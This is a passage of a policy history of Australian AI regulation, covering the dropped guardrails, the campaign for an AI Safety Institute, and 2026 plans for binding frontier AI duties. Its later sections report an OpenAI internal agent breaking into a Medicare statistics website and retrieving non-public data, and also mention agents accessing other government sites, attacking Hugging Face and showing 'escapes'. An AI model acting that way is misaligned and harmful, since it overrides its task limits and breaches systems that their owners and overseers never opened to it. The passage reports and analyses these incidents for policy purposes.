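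Reports differed on whether the government had paused the guardrails or abandoned them. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business the pause it wanted and partly met unions' demands for a say in how employers introduce AI. The law firm MinterEllison told clients in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI act and that the government wouldn't make the guardrails mandatory. Another law firm, Piper Alderman, concluded in *Australia now has a national AI plan* that the government had officially abandoned them. The government returned to binding rules in November 2026, aiming them at frontier AI companies.

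It's hard to say how much industry pressure decided the matter. Business groups had preferred existing law since 2023, and the government chose to rely on it. But the Productivity Commission and a minister focused on investment also favoured that approach, so the government may already have been moving towards it. Ayres said the plan was about capturing economic opportunities, sharing the benefits and keeping Australians safe, in that order, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025).

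Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* quoted David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, as saying that Australians deserved real protections, "not glib assurances". His party had enough Senate votes to help Labor pass an AI act against the opposition's wishes, so the government had a plausible route through Parliament and chose not to take it. *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* also described the decision as out of step with public opinion, though people who support regulation in surveys may still vote on housing and the cost of living.

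### Whether existing law is enough

Australia's privacy, consumer, workplace and discrimination laws already apply to people who use AI, and businesses and regulators know how they work. Amending them one at a time lets the government learn as it goes and makes it less likely that two regulators will demand different paperwork for the same product. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* notes that the lighter approach reduces the compliance burden on companies, although they still need to manage their use of AI responsibly.

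The government's proposals paper gives a good example of regulating AI under existing law. In 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, saw that search engines were adding generative AI and asked the industry to change its draft code. The new code came into force in March 2024. Among other things, it requires search companies to take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI search results. A standard for other online services, with duties for some high-risk AI products, followed within months. Both were introduced under a 2021 act, probably sooner than Parliament would have passed an AI act.

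But it worked because Parliament had already given the commissioner power to impose preventative rules on that industry. No regulator had similar power over the training of general-purpose models. The eSafety rules concern illegal and restricted material, so they don't help much with a model that can break into a hospital's computers.

An article for the Lowy Institute called the reliance on old laws "a structural gamble". It argued that Ayres hadn't explained how he would manage risks that cut across privacy, competition, employment, national security and democracy. Each regulator might do its own job properly and still leave the larger problem to somebody else. The department had given a similar warning in 2024, that reforming one sector at a time was already producing gaps and inconsistent protection.

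Australian consumer law gives people remedies when a product is unsafe or doesn't do what the seller promised, which works well enough for simple products such as toasters. The charity Good Ancestors argued in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* that AI's abilities have advanced faster than the methods for making it safe, and that this creates basic problems for consumer law. If nobody knows how to make a general-purpose model reliably safe, it's difficult to say what level of safety a buyer can reasonably expect. A person harmed by a cyberattack may also never have bought the model that made it possible.

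Existing law can probably handle much of the harm that rights groups worry about, if the government funds regulators adequately and closes the gaps they find. For example, the government could address biased hiring software by making discrimination easier to prove. Existing law is much less suited to the dangers of frontier AI, where the aim is to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or losing control of it.

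## The campaign for an Australian AI Safety Institute and the 2025 election scorecard

Tim Ayres announced that Australia would set up an AI safety institute a week before he released the plan that dropped the guardrails. Australians for AI Safety, the campaign run by Good Ancestors, had been asking for an institute since August 2024. From March 2025 its letters asked for both the institute and an AI Act, and supported the two requests with the same signatories and much the same opinion polls. The government agreed to the institute but refused the Act, which makes it easier to judge what the campaign contributed.

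### What Australia signed in Seoul

The campaign's main argument was that Australia had already promised an institute. At an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of Australia, Canada, eight other countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024). Australia also joined a new international network of AI safety institutes, although it had no institute of its own. Its industry department would coordinate the work instead, according to HR Career's *Seoul tech safety backed*.

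Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) stated that participants in the AI Seoul Summit had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and that only Australia had yet to establish one. The annex on safety science uses weaker wording. In the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" public or government-backed institutions, including AI safety institutes. This wording praises the work but doesn't promise to do it, and the declaration wasn't a treaty.

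The claim that Australia was alone is also doubtful. In its press releases, the campaign named institutes in Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but none in France, Germany or Italy. Kate Chaney, an independent MP who also wanted an institute urgently, added Germany and the EU in her *AI Policy Whitepaper*. If the campaign counted looser arrangements in the remaining countries, then Australia's own arrangements arguably should have counted too.

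Ministers don't seem to have used that defence. When the government finally announced the institute, Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, both called it a commitment Australia had made in Seoul.

### Forty experts and a senator

The campaign first called for an institute at the Senate inquiry into adopting AI. More than 40 Australian AI experts signed a joint submission asking for one, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. They argued that people often learn safety lessons only after something goes wrong, and that Australia couldn't risk doing this with systems that might match or surpass human abilities.

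Good Ancestors also sent its own submission, which it describes in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*. It wanted the institute to evaluate advanced models, drive research on their safety and work with its foreign counterparts. It also asked the government to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, because someone with a capable AI system might otherwise order the material for a dangerous pathogen.

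Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors testified to senators on 16 August 2024 that the National AI Centre was responsible for getting people to use AI, a goal that competed with safety. He said Australia needed a separate body on the British model. Soroush Pour, who runs the start-up Harmony Intelligence, testified with him and said an institute could help create an export industry. His company tests AI models for governments and laboratories, so it would probably benefit.

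At the same inquiry, Lee Hickin of Microsoft spoke in favour of joining the network of institutes. An institute would mostly give companies like Microsoft a contact in the federal government, while an AI Act would have put duties on them.

The most helpful legislator the campaign won over was David Pocock, an independent senator from Canberra. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he said, "That seems very doable to me". In November he quoted Sadler's testimony and recommended that the government fund a national AI safety centre in its next budget (Pocock, 2024, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*). He also wanted the government to introduce a bill on the guardrails in the next sitting period.

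These were his own recommendations. The campaign complained that neither major party had taken a position on an institute. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, senators from the main opposition Coalition, wanted to protect cybersecurity and democratic institutions without limiting AI's potential benefits for jobs and productivity. An institute would have suited those aims quite well.

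Good Ancestors then asked the Treasury for between $8 million and $50 million a year for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). It argued that AI could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, but that people would be slow to adopt technology they didn't trust. An institute would cost very little compared with those figures, but Good Ancestors had little direct evidence at the time that one would increase trust.

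Good Ancestors could afford a longer campaign than its Canadian counterpart, AIGS, which refused American grants. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, recommended $580,236 over two years for Good Ancestors' advocacy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*. Half that amount is several times what AIGS raised in 2025.

### The election letter and scorecard

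On 24 March 2025, with an election due by May, the campaign published an open letter asking the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. More than 200 people had signed by 7 April, according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). The signatories included AI experts, public figures and concerned citizens, and the best known was probably Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote a book on existential risk.

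The letter's signatories compared AI to aviation and argued that Australians would hesitate to use AI until the country had a system to assure them it was safe. The comparison supports the act more than the institute. People trust airlines partly because a regulator can ground unsafe planes, and an advisory body has no similar power.

The campaign also launched a scorecard, which compared parties and candidates on the same two policies:

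- a well-funded, independent institute that could test frontier models, research their risks and advise the government
- an act that would place mandatory guardrails and clear liability on the developers and deployers of high-risk and general-purpose AI

Voters could look up the candidates in their electorate. The main graphic gave a party a green tick if it supported the policies and an orange question mark if its position was unclear. Voters could also read the major parties' replies and experts' assessments of them. If a local candidate hadn't given a position, the website helped voters email the candidate to ask for one.

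The campaign announced the results on 30 April, three days before the election, in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four parties fully supported both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party. Pocock and some other independents did too. The Libertarian Party mostly opposed the policies, calling them "government schemes".

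Labor and the Coalition both got question marks. The Coalition accused Labor of holding roundtables and commissioning reports instead of acting, but didn't say whether it would support an institute or an act. The campaign didn't announce how many candidates answered, so it's impossible to work out the response rate or how many independents supported the policies.

The campaign also held an online town hall on 9 April. It invited David Shoebridge of the Greens, Ed Husic of Labor and Sussan Ley of the Liberals, and Shoebridge accepted. The panel included people who didn't necessarily agree with the open letter.

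The campaign expected a close election. If neither major party won a majority in the House, whichever formed government would need votes from the Greens and independents, who were the scorecard's main supporters. They could then ask for an institute or an act in return. But Labor won easily, so the promises the campaign had collected mattered much less.

Australians for AI Safety said afterwards that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard, which it took as a sign that AI safety was becoming a national issue. That number was well under 1% of the roughly 18 million Australians enrolled to vote. Some users may have changed their votes because of the scorecard, but the campaign offered no evidence that any did.

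Less is known about what volunteers did in person. Sadler later thanked supporters who had "contacted MPs", but the campaign doesn't seem to have published an account of any meeting between a volunteer and their local member.

### What Australians told pollsters

The campaign relied heavily on surveys to argue that politicians lagged behind public opinion. Its press releases cited the following results, usually without sample sizes or exact question wording.

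| Survey | Results the campaign cited |
|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2023 | Australians were more nervous about AI than people in any other country surveyed |
| Lowy Institute, cited in August 2024 | More than half thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits |
| University of Queensland, 2024 | 8 in 10 thought preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority; 9 in 10 supported a new regulatory body; the most common choice for the government's focus was "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" |
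| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | One-third trusted AI systems; half had experienced or seen harm from AI; more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation |
| University of Queensland, November 2025 | 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe; 90% would trust AI more if Australia had an institute working to understand its risks |

The campaign was sometimes careless with these figures. In March 2025 it said 8 in 10 people wanted Australia to lead on international AI governance, but its white paper later put the figure at 94%. The white paper also gave 78% as the share of Australians worried about negative outcomes from AI, while a press release gave the same number as the share who wanted stronger regulation. The mistakes don't change the overall finding, because every survey found a lot of concern.

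It's harder to know how much people cared. Almost anyone would agree that preventing extinction should be a priority, including people who think extinction from AI is very unlikely. The 2024 Queensland survey also found that two-thirds of Australians would support a six-month pause in AI development, a more drastic measure than any in the campaign's letter. If people had felt strongly about this, the major parties would probably have found it harder to leave the scorecard unanswered.

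A later survey for the philanthropic foundation Minderoo gives a better idea of how closely Australians were following the subject. Only 9% had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan (*Safe AI Campaign Research Report*, 2026). When the choice was between strict and minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones, but a balanced approach, which nearly every politician claims to support, was the most popular answer when it was also offered.

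### New ministers and a white paper

The open letter that Ayres received on his first day as minister, 14 May 2025, also went to Charlton. By then it had hundreds of signatures. Good Ancestors added a white paper, which it summarises on its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* page (2025). For 2025, the charity recommended that the government:

- launch an AI safety institute
- recruit leading Australian AI experts working overseas to its expert panel
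- introduce an AI Act, with flexible regulations to define high-risk systems
- add specific guidance on advanced AI to the voluntary safety standard
- bid to host an international AI safety summit
- invest in computing infrastructure that uses Australia's clean energy

For later years, Good Ancestors suggested a global treaty that could limit how capable AI systems become. ControlAI was focusing its meetings with Canadian legislators on a similar idea, but Good Ancestors gave it much less prominence. It opened its case to the new ministers with trust and productivity, which were already government priorities. This made the paper easier for a minister to accept, but a minister could also accept the economic argument without thinking much about loss of control.

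By August, Labor was openly divided over AI regulation. Husic, now out of cabinet, still wanted economy-wide rules, while Ayres preferred to rely on existing regulators. In *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, Good Ancestors said both camps were partly right, because existing rules could deal with some risks if the government funded regulators properly, but general-purpose AI also created new risks. This was reasonable, and an institute was useful under either approach. The charity kept asking for both an institute and an act, including after OpenAI released GPT-5 that month (*New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*).

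### A small institute

Ayres and Charlton (2025) announced the decision on 25 November in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute would assess new AI capabilities, publish research, work with foreign institutes and advise the government where it might need to update laws. It would be part of the industry department, although the campaign had asked for an independent body. Ayres expected it to open early in 2026.

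CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025) gives the budget as $29.9 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year. That is slightly less than the lowest figure Good Ancestors had requested. The government later gave the total as $29.8 million and promised $7.9 million a year from 2029–30 (Australian Government, 2026). The ongoing funding was a gain for the campaign, because Pocock had complained in 2024 that Husic kept creating temporary bodies.

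Pocock was still unhappy with the amount. At a Senate hearing in 2026, he compared it with the British institute's $120 million a year and the Canadian institute's $50 million over five years, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. Britain has about two and a half times Australia's population, so it was spending around six times as much per person. The Australian institute had only $3.5 million for its first financial year. Ayres replied that the investment was "substantial" and that the institute would get stronger over time.

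Good Ancestors had meanwhile surveyed 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy about what the institute should do and what would attract them to work there. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 58.2% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, and broader problems, such as bias and privacy, while 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks and 11.2% on the broader problems. The majority's preference for covering both is notable because safety advocates often talk as if the two subjects compete.

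Ninety per cent of them said an overly bureaucratic culture would put them off. More than half said they wouldn't join an institute with less than $10 million a year, and the institute got less than that. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and a group campaigning for a larger institute had good reason to publicise that answer. Still, the result is evidence that a small budget could also make it harder to recruit.

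The institute did find staff, including Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force and became its general manager for AI governance. In July 2026, Charlton told an AI safety forum that the institute was already testing some of the world's most powerful models, and the institute says it collaborates with frontier laboratories under formal agreements. But *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, complained that Britain's institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, while Australia's had not been given the chance. The article attributed this to the difference in funding. Britain's institute was also two years older, so it had had more time to build relationships with the companies.

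Hunter Jay, a software engineer who had asked for an institute in his 2024 submission, was glad to get one but thought the government still didn't understand the danger. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he complained that ministers had ignored AI-assisted attacks and loss of control. He was largely right about loss of control, but the government had mentioned the criminal use of AI and a group of agencies working on synthetic biology and AI.

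### How much credit the campaign deserves

Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. In *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Australians for AI Safety also said the institute answered calls dating back to 2023. That is an exaggeration, because the 2023 letter asked for support for safety research and the campaign was proposing an AI commission at the time.

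The 2024 Senate inquiry provides better evidence of advocates' influence. Sadler asked the committee for an institute, Pocock quoted him in recommending one, and the government's 2026 reply to the inquiry listed the institute in its response to Pocock. But the reply came four months after the institute was announced, so it can't show that Pocock's recommendation caused the decision.

Ministers attributed the institute to the commitment Australia had made in Seoul. In his *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), Ayres said that the government had signed up to that commitment in Australia's own interest and had spent the previous few months making sure it got the institute right. Officials' advice from those months isn't public, but officials would have had their own reasons to want an institute, since their department was already coordinating Australia's part in the international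 network. An Australian non-profit had also taken part in three of the network's testing exercises, according to Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025*.

The Seoul summit can't be the whole explanation, though, because the government announced nothing for 18 months afterwards. During that time the campaign kept reminding ministers, senators and journalists of the commitment, and presented it as firmer than it was. Ayres and Charlton later described it in almost the same way. They may have got that interpretation from their own department, but the campaign made the commitment harder to forget. Australia would probably have set up an institute eventually, but the campaign may well have made it happen sooner.

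### Why there was no act

The important differences between the two requests were what each would cost and who would object. The campaign put the same effort into both, and the public supported regulation at least as strongly as anything else the pollsters asked about, so neither the campaign's effort nor public opinion can explain why the results were so different.

The government could create an institute with a few million dollars in the mid-year budget update. An act would have had to pass both houses and would probably have needed a regulator with many more staff. It would also have imposed costs on companies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, industry had warned during the consultation that mandatory guardrails could hinder productivity and innovation. But the Business Council of Australia had called for an institute, as had the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers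 Australia.

The United States was another obstacle. In March 2025, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plan to regulate high-risk AI models. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) warned that an AI Act might therefore face a "rocky political path", and recommended an institute as a step Australia could take immediately without that risk. The prediction was right, though the ministers said nothing at the announcement to show that fear of American retaliation influenced them.

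The institute also suited Ayres's plan to rely on existing law, because it could do the necessary work of spotting AI problems that the law didn't cover. Asking for both measures may therefore have made it easier for the government to refuse the act, since it could point to the institute when accused of doing nothing about safety. But asking only for an act would have been riskier, because the campaign might have ended 2025 with neither.

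Charlton preferred an institute for a different reason. He said any rules the government made that day would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. This is a fair objection to a law that lists particular models or fixes a computing threshold, but it's much less convincing against a duty to test a model before release or keep records. Good Ancestors had also proposed flexible regulations for the parts that would change.

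Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed* reported that Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger" after Ayres released the plan. He was right that the institute couldn't force companies to do anything, but the campaign had never asked for it to have that power. The campaign wanted the institute to find dangerous models and the act to make companies deal with them, but the government had agreed only to the institute.

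## The 2026 Medicare breach and Australia's plan for binding frontier AI rules

At the start of 2026, Australia's approach to frontier AI was to fund a small safety institute and rely on existing law. The government had also scrapped its proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) described what remained as little more than a single dot point. Eight months later, ministers promised binding duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. In the meantime, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had committed to new legislation before he knew about the breach.

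### What Albanese promised in July

In July 2026, Albanese confirmed that Labor would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. Information Age, a magazine published by the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called this a major policy pivot. Albanese also announced an Office of AI and promised a single national framework for AI policy, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests*.

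Safety was only one reason for the plan. Albanese has said that AI companies need "social licence", meaning public tolerance of an industry, and many Australians were unhappy about data centres and the power they use. A JWS Research survey in August found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The government was also worried about depending on American technology. The Academy complained that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the most advanced models the month before, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals.

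The government aimed to introduce a bill on data centres and frontier models by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Meanwhile, a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was holding an inquiry. Its 12 members came from both houses and included Labor and Liberal legislators and independents. Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired the committee, and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam was deputy chair.

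### The agent and the Medicare website

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information.

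The government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later and took the website offline on 15 September after confirming the flaw.

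The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until 19 September. That afternoon, someone in the responsible minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute. It hadn't. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, because people would ask when it had been told. Albanese told the public about the breach later that month.

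### OpenAI and Anthropic at the inquiry

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, testified in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said OpenAI had delayed telling the government because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company has confirmed that its agents recently accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

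Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would set "clear expectations", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Anthropic also supported compulsory reporting. It said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government system. Its head of safeguards said that if the company found one, it would notify Australian authorities within days even without a requirement to do so.

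This agreement was useful to the government, but the companies weren't giving up much. They had just had months of bad publicity about incidents they had disclosed late, and a common deadline would apply to their competitors too. A duty to get permission before training or releasing a model would have been much harder to accept, and neither company offered that.

The committee expected to hear that week from AI safety organisations, academics, unions, creatives, banks and data centre operators. Most press coverage was about OpenAI's apology and about copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the committee in writing that Australia would have to change its copyright laws if it wanted them to train models there. Annabelle Herd, who runs the Australian Recording Industry Association, said artists would be "the roadkill in the rush to this AI deal".

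### An argument with Toby Walsh

Toby Walsh, a professor at the University of New South Wales and one of Australia's best-known AI researchers, wrote in *The Guardian* the day after the hearing that he was disappointed committee members hadn't asked Kwon a few harder questions. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't sent it those questions himself, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026).

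Duniam had a point. Few legislators know enough about AI to challenge a company's account of its own systems, and an expert can do more good by preparing them beforehand than by assessing their performance afterwards. Advocates hold private briefings for this purpose. But Walsh wasn't working for the committee, and members could have asked him to suggest questions. The argument can't have affected the committee's first recommendations, which it had sent to Albanese nine days earlier.

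Walsh is also hard to classify as a safety advocate. Earlier in the year he had warned that Australia's lack of guardrails left young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", a concern closer to those of rights groups.

### What the security agencies wanted

The committee heard some of its strongest evidence for compulsory reporting from the government's own officials. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the country's cyberintelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), told members that ASD was learning about AI agents' abnormal behaviour and escapes largely from the media and voluntary conversations, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*.

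She and other officials also wanted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to train their models in Australia. ASD could already use the most advanced models, but only through a digital connection with the United States. The chief AI officer of the Department of Defence said the military couldn't rely on overseas technology that someone having a bad day could turn off. Training in Australia would also give officials what a deputy secretary in the prime minister's department called "access and influence" with the companies.

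Persuading companies to build in Australia is a sensible answer to the country's lack of power over foreign developers, because the government can inspect their work more easily there. But it also gives the government an investment to lose if its regulator is too strict.

### The letter of 12 October

On 12 October, six days after the OpenAI hearing, Briskey and Duniam signed a letter to Albanese with advice ahead of the committee's final report. They recommended independent safety audits of the leading AI companies by experts who would have access to the companies' systems and would have to report risks and incidents to the government. Companies deploying frontier models or agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises an ABC News report.

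They also wanted:

- early access to new models for ASD, as a condition of training frontier models in Australia
- an immediate review of how the government protects its own data
- monitoring of the risk that people will use AI to develop biological weapons

Good Ancestors had raised the danger of biological weapons with the Senate in 2024 and again in its 2025 white paper. By the time the committee wrote its letter, many others had raised it too, so the match is only weak evidence of the charity's influence.

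The two signatures probably mattered more for the bill's prospects than any single recommendation. Labor can pass a bill in the Senate with the votes of either the Coalition or the Greens. The Coalition senators on the 2024 AI inquiry had dissented, but two years later a Liberal senator asked a Labor prime minister to audit AI companies.

### Six duties and a regulator

On 10 November, Albanese and three of his ministers announced that the standards would include compulsory safety and security rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

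1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. allow independent evaluation of the models
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The law firm found that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter.

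Albanese called Australia a "first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The claim is generous, because since August 2025 the European Union has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them and report serious incidents. But the plan was a large change from the previous December, when ministers refused to write any AI act.

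The government did not release a draft bill with the announcement. It now expects to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to Parliament in 2027, later than it had planned before the committee's letter. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that officials were writing the legislation, which would include the regulator.

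Much of the plan's effect will depend on choices ministers haven't announced. They describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, which is too vague for a company to know whether it is covered. The bill could use computing power, capability, revenue or some other test to decide who is covered. Ministers also haven't said what counts as a serious risk or an incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be, whether directors could be personally liable, or when the duties will start.

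The evaluations need people as well as legal powers. The institute has a small budget and would now have to examine models from several of the world's richest companies. Prins Ralson, the chief executive of ACS, asked where the qualified evaluators were in the plan. It's a good question, though he had an interest in asking it because ACS represents the kind of people the government would have to hire.

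### Testing the duties on the Medicare breach

The breach gives a rough idea of what the six duties could do. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then 29 days to tell Services Australia. The government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the second delay from weeks to days. In late September or early October, with new monitoring in place, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, so a deadline of two or three days seems practical. But a deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident wouldn't have shortened the first delay, which was the longest. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first two duties could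 have shortened that delay if the regulator interpreted "security controls" and "manage serious risks" to include monitoring agents while they run.

Independent evaluation might not have helped. Evaluators usually test a finished model shortly before its release, but this agent was running inside OpenAI and nobody outside had access to it. An evaluator would have needed to see the company's internal work while it was happening.

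The government was to blame for the last nine days. A law regulating AI companies can't make an agency read its email, but the new regulator could at least give companies a single contact address, staffed by a duty officer.

The fourth duty is also to notify the government, which might not tell anyone else. While Services Australia was still investigating the breach, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without mutual agreement. He had a legitimate reason, since his team was still fixing the flaw. But advocates and journalists would need some right to see incident reports later to tell whether the rules were working.

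### The rapid review and a new crime

The government had asked its agencies in September for a rapid review of the breach, led by the prime minister's department. It released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, though several only ask it to consider or explore something. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with time limits, of cyber incidents caused by agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a system's users didn't intend. The review also recommended considering criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

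The full review remains secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed that Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good". Outsiders can't check this claim, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's evidence that Services Australia might never have noticed the agent.

The most novel suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that behaved harmfully and hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Serious crimes usually require that somebody intended the act, knew about it or was reckless. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break into anything, so a prosecutor would have had trouble proving any of these. The new offence would avoid this problem because the company's guilt would depend only on what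 it did to prevent the harm.

It could also apply earlier than the most serious offence in Canada's AIDA, which would have covered only people who supplied a dangerous system to others. OpenAI hadn't supplied the Medicare agent to anyone. But a court would have to decide what steps were reasonable for a technology that its makers can't fully predict, and whether copying some unpublished statistics counts as harm.

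Several AI experts had called for OpenAI's prosecution. The Australian Federal Police said in early November that they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't begun an investigation. They were answering a question from Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had called for a safety institute. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

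### The committee's final report

By the beginning of December, the committee had published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, which makes 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), these include more money for the AI Safety Institute, a standing parliamentary committee on AI, and deadlines for reporting incidents.

Its most useful idea for frontier AI is to embed evaluators in the companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. These evaluators could see experiments on internal agents, which would address the weakness the Medicare breach exposed. Since most frontier models come from abroad, the committee suggested that companies training elsewhere could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to put its own staff in every laboratory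 in San Francisco, but the arrangement depends on the American or British institutes getting such access and sharing what they learn.

The committee also wanted to extend "limited-use protections", which stop a regulator from using the information in a company's compulsory report as grounds for a penalty. The regulator could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what it found. The rapid review had recommended exploring something similar, and aviation regulators have long used the same approach to encourage pilots to report mistakes. But a company could report a serious failure promptly and then argue that the regulator's whole case came from its report. Parliament would have to write the exception carefully, particularly if it also created a "failure to prevent" offence.

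David Pocock, the independent senator who had backed the campaign for an institute, wrote a dissenting report. On copyright, he argued that AI companies should have to ask permission before using people's work, and that Parliament should leave copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforced it. His colleagues had recommended a system to pay creators when companies train on their work in Australia, without expressly requiring permission.

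The report also discussed data centres at length. The committee wanted a licensing framework for large ones, which would have to supply their own power and might have to set aside some computing capacity for the public interest. The Australian Academy of Science had been one of the most enthusiastic supporters of the guardrails in 2024, but its *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* mostly asked for computers, and proposed a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for them.

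### How the duties compare with what advocates asked for

Australians for AI Safety had asked for an AI Act with mandatory guardrails in its 2025 election letter, so the dropped guardrails are a reasonable indication of what it wanted. Good Ancestors had also made more specific requests.

| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest earlier request or guardrail | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Third guardrail, on protecting systems from attack | The new duty expressly covers development as well as deployment |
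| Managing serious risks | Good Ancestors' 2024 request for a duty to look for and manage foreseeable risks | Ministers haven't defined "serious" |
| Independent evaluation | The campaign's 2025 request for an institute able to test frontier models | Companies would have to cooperate |
| Rapid incident reports | Ninth guardrail, which included disclosing certain training runs to the government | The government would hear after something had gone wrong |
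| Published safety frameworks | First guardrail, on publishing how a company would comply | The new frameworks deal with safety and security in particular |
| Responding to new standards | Good Ancestors' 2025 request for flexible regulations under an AI Act | Very little |

The government therefore proposed duties for frontier companies that were close to what the campaign wanted. Its plan went further on evaluation than the guardrails, which might have let developers assess themselves. The largest omission is that none of the six duties clearly requires companies to disclose training runs.

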